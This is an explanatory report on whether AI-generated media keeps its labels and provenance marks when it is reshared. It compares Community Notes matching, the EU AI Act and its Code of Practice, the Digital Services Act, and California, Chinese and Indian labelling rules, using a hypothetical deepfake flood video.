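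A note has to be written and approved by raters only once to cover every copy that the matching software recognises, and copies posted after that can carry it almost from the first view. The match still works if the manifest is gone, the logo has been erased and the new poster has written a different caption, provided the picture still looks enough like the original.

The best available count of how often notes appear on posts sharing the same image comes from the first weeks of the war between Israel and Hamas in 2023. ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found 22 posts by verified accounts that contained an AI-generated image of a man leading five children through rubble. X displayed notes on this image thousands of times, but only 7 of the 22 posts had one.

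Across the whole investigation, about 80% of 2,000 posts with debunked claims had no note. Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, cited the many automatic matches as a sign that the system worked. He said the software was designed for high precision, to avoid matching media that differ meaningfully, and that the team planned to improve it. Twenty-two posts of one image are a small sample, and the count is three years old.

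The benefit of notes on later copies depends on the matching rate. Suppose a note present from the start halves a copy's reposts, about the effect of the fastest notes in the table. Reposts of later copies would then fall by half if the software recognised every copy, but by about 16% at a matching rate of 7 in 22. Any implied truth effect on the copies without a note would reduce the benefit further.

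Precise matching matters because a note that rebuts one caption may be wrong for a post with a different caption, and so may a "misleading" label. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a more cautious rule for its own apps. Contributors must agree that a note should also go on identical or nearly identical posts, and Meta adds it only within the same app. Requiring agreement should prevent some mistakes, but it adds another delay.

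When a post is copied to another company's platform, the note is not copied with it. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, tested whether notes could be carried over. They took 340 claims that had received a helpful note on X in the last week of May 2026 and searched for them on Bluesky, a smaller network that allows outsiders to run labelling services. They found 140 of the claims there, in 916 matching posts. For 48% of those posts, the note already existed when the post appeared.

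The study covers claims made in text. The researchers excluded notes that depended on an attached picture or video, including those about AI-generated media. The excluded notes made up nearly half of those left after earlier filtering. A copied video is in some ways easier to recognise than a reworded claim, since software can compare the pictures directly. With text, the researchers' automatic system found about 70% of the known matches. In a separate test, about 27% of the notes it attached did not belong on the post.

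## What European, Californian and Asian laws require when content is reshared

A Community Note appears only on one company's service, and platforms can change their own labelling rules at any time, but laws can bind every company that handles a clip. By December 2026 the European Union, California, China and India all had laws on labelling synthetic media. All four require the company behind an AI generator to mark what it produces, but they differ on who must keep or restore the disclosure when someone copies and reposts it.

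The hobbyist's flood video illustrates how the laws differ. A stranger reposted it on TikTok as live news, and someone else sent it to a family chat as a screen recording. Suppose these events took place under each law in turn, after 2 December 2026, when the EU's marking duty began to cover older generators.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, meaning companies that offer an AI system under their own name, to mark the system's images, video, audio and text in a way that software can read. Deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system professionally, must tell viewers when an image, video or recording is a deepfake. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes realistic places and events as well as people, so the flood video is one.

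Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking. The law firm COBALT (2026) attributes this delay to an amending regulation that took effect six days before Article 50. The deployers' duty was not delayed. Neither duty covers images, video or audio generated before 2 August, so neither applies to anything people made with the Sora app, which closed in April.

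The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July, explain who falls into each group. They are not binding, but national authorities will rely on them when enforcing the law. Under the guidelines, the companies and people who handled the flood video have these duties:

- The company behind the generator must mark the video.
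- The hobbyist has no duty, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.
- The stranger has no duty either. He used no AI, so he is not a deployer, even though he gave the video a false caption.
- TikTok only passed on other people's content, so it is neither a provider nor a deployer of this video.

The exemption for private users is wide. One example of exempt use in the guidelines is deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. The Commission's May draft had suggested that such posts would not be exempt, using the example of someone who publicly posts a deepfake of a mayor. The exemption now depends mostly on money, since anyone who regularly earns from an activity counts as a professional. Many of the accounts that publish AI videos in bulk would therefore have to label them, but a private person who posts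 one very convincing fake would not.

The guidelines "strongly" encourage platforms and other distributors to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act does not oblige them to. A broadcaster that shows a private person's deepfake may have to label it under media law or professional codes. Deployers should take proportionate steps to keep their own labels visible to their foreseeable audience, for example through contracts with distributors. Such contracts can bind an advertising partner but not a stranger who downloads the advertisement.

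Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires disclosure by the time a person is first exposed to the content, and the European Commission reads this as applying separately to each new person. The relatives in the family chat are therefore entitled, in principle, to learn that the flood is synthetic, but no one who handled the clip after the hobbyist had a duty under the Act to tell them.

The provider's machine-readable mark does not fill the gap by itself. The guidelines treat first exposure to such a mark as the moment when someone decides to check the file and opens a detection tool. On this reading, someone who never thinks to check has not reached that moment.

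The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) asked in June who would be liable if someone removed a robust mark from a deepfake and spread the result. Under the July guidelines, which partly resolve this question, the provider is responsible for making its marking as good as is technically feasible, and platforms are responsible under other laws. The person who removed the mark may have broken the generator's terms of use, but the AI Act has no rule against removing the mark or spreading the result unless that person is also a provider or deployer.

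### The Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply with Article 50 by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts wrote. The Code states that no single marking technique is currently good enough for content that can spread online, so signatories must use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. According to IPTC (2026), C2PA's standard is the only one that meets the Code's description of signed metadata, though the Code does not name it.

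The Code requires marks and detectors, together, to keep working after content is recompressed, screenshotted, cropped or filmed off a screen, as far as is technically feasible. Signatories must also offer a detection tool, usually free, and by 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work with one another's. That would help people who, in 2026, had to guess which company's detector to try.

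The Code's rules on removal are narrower. Signatories must try to keep existing metadata when someone feeds a marked file into their AI systems. They must also forbid users to remove it deliberately, and must not sell tools made for removing marks. If the stranger had enlarged the video with a signatory's AI editor, that editor should have kept the metadata. TikTok has no equivalent duty. The Code only encourages signatories to preserve metadata on platforms they run, and TikTok was not on the list of signatories in September.

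The European Commission (2026) listed Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories of the providers' section, but not Midjourney or xAI, the company behind Grok. Google and Meta both own generators and platforms. Either could fully comply with the Code when its generator marks a video and still delete the mark when a user uploads that video to YouTube or Instagram.

Under the Code, deployers should place a visible "AI" icon, or an equivalent label, in the content itself. This is the right approach for resharing because the label stays with the picture when someone downloads it. However, the Code also accepts a notice that the app lays over the picture, provided it looks to viewers as if it were on the content, and that notice is lost in a download.

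Under the Code, videos must show the icon at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people take screenshots and cut clips. How well this works depends on the interval. If the icon appears for three seconds out of every thirty, a screenshot taken at a random moment has a 10% chance of including it, and a random ten-second clip has about a 43% chance of including at least part of its appearance. Showing the icon throughout would raise both figures to 100%, but the Code only encourages that.

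Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that have not signed the Code can expect closer questioning, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 by early December 2026, but the deadline for older generators had only just passed. The gaps found in the August test of public detectors suggest that regulators will need to act.

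### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU mainly regulates the TikTok copy through a different law, the Digital Services Act. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on realistic fake images, audio and video among the measures they can take.

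This provision is better designed for resharing than Article 50 because it concerns what appears on the platform's own screens, regardless of whether the hobbyist, the stranger or a professional posted the video. It also covers fakes made without AI, such as the slowed-down Pelosi clips, although a genuine video with only a false caption would fit its wording less well.

The EU's Digital Services Act lists marking synthetic media as only one of several possible measures. A platform must deal with the risk, but it can argue that some other combination of measures is enough. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines go further and advise platforms to keep labels on shared posts, but they aren't binding. Regulators judge a platform's whole system under the Act, so TikTok would not break it merely by missing a single reshared video. A long record of ignoring readable marks would be much harder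 to defend.

### California's rule against stripping

California's AI Transparency Act has applied to generators since 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that it covers systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. Each image, video or audio file they generate must contain a hidden disclosure with the system's name and version, the date and a unique identifier. The company must also offer users a visible label, which they can decline. The law calls this label a "manifest disclosure", but it is unrelated to a C2PA manifest.

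California's Act addresses resharing by regulating platforms and puts no duty on individual users. A 2025 amendment requires large online platforms, from 1 January 2027, to look for provenance data in the content they distribute and show users what they find. It also bars them, as far as is technically feasible, from knowingly stripping provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body.

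This rule targets the deletion that the Washington Post found in its Sora test. If YouTube kept the record in the hobbyist's Short and in downloaded copies, the stranger's file could reach TikTok with the record intact, and the rule would then require TikTok to read the record and show it to viewers.

The rule has limits even as written. A platform that re-encodes video might argue that it doesn't "knowingly" remove the data, though that excuse is weak after years of publicity. The wording fits Content Credentials well, but a private watermark may not follow any recognised specification, in which case the rule may not cover it. The rule also can't help with screen recordings, such as the one in the family chat, and the stranger could have made one himself instead of downloading the file.

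A 2026 bill, AB 2713, would ban platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from files that users download, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026), an analysis of the April version. The bill would also let platforms offer the data separately, in a form that people can't easily attach to unrelated content.

The second change has a sensible purpose, which is to make it harder to pair a genuine record with a fake. But a person who receives the video and its record separately will probably upload only the video. The ban on stripping records from downloads would matter more for copies, if it covered the ordinary download button.

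Another bill, SB 1000, would remove the million-user threshold and drop the visible-label option. In August, Morgan Lewis advised companies to check the status of both bills before finalizing their plans. State lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Private individuals can't sue under the Act.

### China's checks at every upload

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate realistic images, voices or video must add a visible label to the content and a hidden one to the file's metadata. Any file they let users download must include the visible label. The accompanying national standard requires a video's label to appear for at least two seconds at the start, where anyone can trim it off.

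The platform must then check every uploaded file. Article 6 of the Measures sets out three outcomes:

1. If the metadata identifies the content as synthetic, the platform must label the post as synthetic.
2. If the metadata contains no such mark but the user declares the content synthetic, the platform must say that it may be synthetic.
3. If neither applies but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI generation, it can treat the content as suspected synthetic content and label it accordingly.

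In all three cases the platform must also write new metadata into the file, giving the platform's name or code and a number for the content. California requires platforms to preserve an existing record, while China also has them replace a missing one. If the stranger had posted the flood video on a Chinese platform that recognised it as synthetic, anyone who downloaded his copy would have received a file with new metadata.

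Anyone who publishes synthetic content must declare it, whoever made it, so the stranger has to declare the clip too. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels, or give others tools for doing so. If the stranger cropped the clip only to fill his screen, he may not have removed the label maliciously. He may also not have known that the video was synthetic, though he could hardly claim this with the hobbyist's caption in front of him.

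A label saying "suspected" gives viewers a more accurate idea of a classifier's reliability than a flat statement would. But the graded wording requires close attention from people scrolling quickly, and none of the label experiments described earlier tested this three-step scale.

Chinese law also lets a company supply generated content without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The company must keep records for at least six months, and the hidden mark should remain.

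In China, enforcement has fallen heavily on the people who post. In February 2026 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These totals, like TikTok's count of labelled videos, do not measure what share of AI content is labelled.

### India's declarations and verification

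Amendments to India's rules for online services took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover audio and visual content that software has created or altered so that it seems real. Services that help people create such content must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata or a similar record, with a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible. These services may not enable anyone to modify, suppress or remove the labels or embedded records.

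Social media services with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic before publishing it, use technical measures to verify the answer, and label the post if either the user or the check confirms that it is. Someone who reuploads another person's content would have to answer the same question as the original uploader.

If the user answered falsely, the result would depend on the platform's verification. A file with intact metadata should be easy to catch, but a screen recording would require a classifier, which produces false alarms. The rules require reasonable measures, so missing a single copy should not put a platform in breach.

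India's rules include an unusual sanction under which a platform that knowingly allows or ignores unlabelled synthetic content can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. For a company with hundreds of millions of Indian users, that threat is much larger than a fine. It also gives platforms a reason to label or delete anything doubtful, including genuine footage. India proposed that labels cover at least a tenth of the picture, but dropped this from the final rules.

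| Who handles the flood video | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's maker | Must add a mark that software can read | Must add a hidden mark and offer a visible one | Must add visible and hidden marks | Must add a visible label and, where feasible, permanent metadata |
| The hobbyist | No duty, unless she posts professionally | No duty | Must declare it | Must declare it on large platforms |
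| The stranger who reposts it | No duty under the AI Act | No duty | Must declare it and not maliciously remove marks | Must declare it on large platforms |
| The platform he uses | Encouraged to keep marks; the largest must reduce systemic risks | From 2027, must read and show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | Must check the file, label the post and add new metadata | If large, must ask the user, verify the answer and label the post |

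### Generators that add no mark

All of these systems work best when the generator has added a mark, but people can run some generators on their own computers with marking switched off. The EU does not exempt open-source AI systems from Article 50, but the article applies only to finished systems. The EU encourages makers of the underlying models to build in marking but does not require it. According to Slaughter and May, an early draft of the Code would have imposed firm duties on model makers that signed it. The final version leaves the decision to them.

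In comments on the Code's second draft, WITNESS (2026) argued that determined disinformation actors face "zero friction". It proposed that those who release a model build marking into it during training, that those who adapt the model preserve the marking where they can, and that websites hosting models make sure the marking is there.

From 2027, California will bar websites that offer AI generators for download from knowingly offering ones that lack the required hidden disclosure. The state's AI Transparency Act already requires companies to withdraw a licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled the disclosure. Neither rule can remove copies that people have already downloaded, and websites outside California's jurisdiction can still host generators that lack the disclosure.

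A marking rule can still be useful without stopping the most determined people. The stranger took a clip that someone else had made with an ordinary commercial tool, and the platforms in between lost its record. Laws on marking and preservation handle that kind of case much better than they handle planned deception, for which platforms need classifiers, notes and removal.

### Privacy

Rules that require marks to persist could also force platforms to keep personal details. A requirement to keep everything in a file would harm the documentary filmmaker whose editing software recorded her name. The European Commission responds that marks under Article 50 concern how content was made, not who made it. According to the guidelines, companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose.

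California bans platforms from stripping digital signatures and "system provenance data", which describes the tool or device used and should not be traceable to a particular user. A platform may therefore delete a filmmaker's name if its software can remove it without removing the protected data.

The law's unique identifier looks anonymous to the public, but a company that keeps records of who generated what could match it to an account. Whether that is a danger depends on how long the company keeps those records and who can demand them. China's labelling law requires companies to keep records for at least six months on users who request unlabelled files.

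### Compelled speech

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge rejected California's compulsory notice on parodies because US law limits the government's power to make people add words to their own speech. The state's AI Transparency Act is easier to defend because it lets users choose whether to add a visible label and requires companies to state plain facts about their products. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, makes it easier for states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising, but courts have not settled how far that reasoning extends to AI output.

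The duties on platforms are more vulnerable to legal challenge. Platforms could argue, as X and Rumble did successfully against AB 2655, that a duty to display provenance data treats them as publishers of users' posts. California could answer that software only shows a record already in the file, so nobody has to decide whether a post is true or a joke. That distinguishes the duty from AB 2655 and answers the objection Rumble's lawyers raised about satire, but it may not persuade a court that sees any compulsory label as editing.

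European law requires a lighter disclosure for deepfakes in evidently satirical works, in a form that does not spoil the work. Whether satire is evident depends partly on where people see it. A lighter notice on Kohls's parody of Harris might have been enough for his own audience but not for Musk's. Musk only reposted the parody, so he would not have been a deployer, the party responsible for disclosure.

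### Labels read as proof of falsehood

Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that a watermark shows only whether someone used AI, not how they used it. He expects people who dislike AI to use detectors to accuse others of cheating. His main concern is text, where AI may only have helped with editing, but the experiment in which labels made people doubt true claims paired with AI images supports a similar worry about pictures.

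The Code states that labels tell people about a work's artificial origin, not whether they can trust it, and it encourages a second layer that distinguishes "generated" from "modified". The guidelines also exempt standard editing, such as colour correction or minor cropping, from the marking duty. These are good rules, but a statement in a legal document does little for viewers who see only a two-letter label in the corner of a picture.

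Masnick also thinks the threat of deepfakes was largely overhyped and that people have rightly called out most AI-altered content. That is hard to accept, at least for social media, because European fact-checkers found that few false posts carried labels.

When Meta signed the Code, it warned that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people" (PPC Land, 2026). Meta has an interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable, since too many labels on harmless posts could teach viewers to ignore them. Article 50 carries the opposite risk. It requires professionals to label their deepfakes but lets anyone else repost them without the label, so viewers may assume the unlabelled copies are real, which is known as the implied truth effect.
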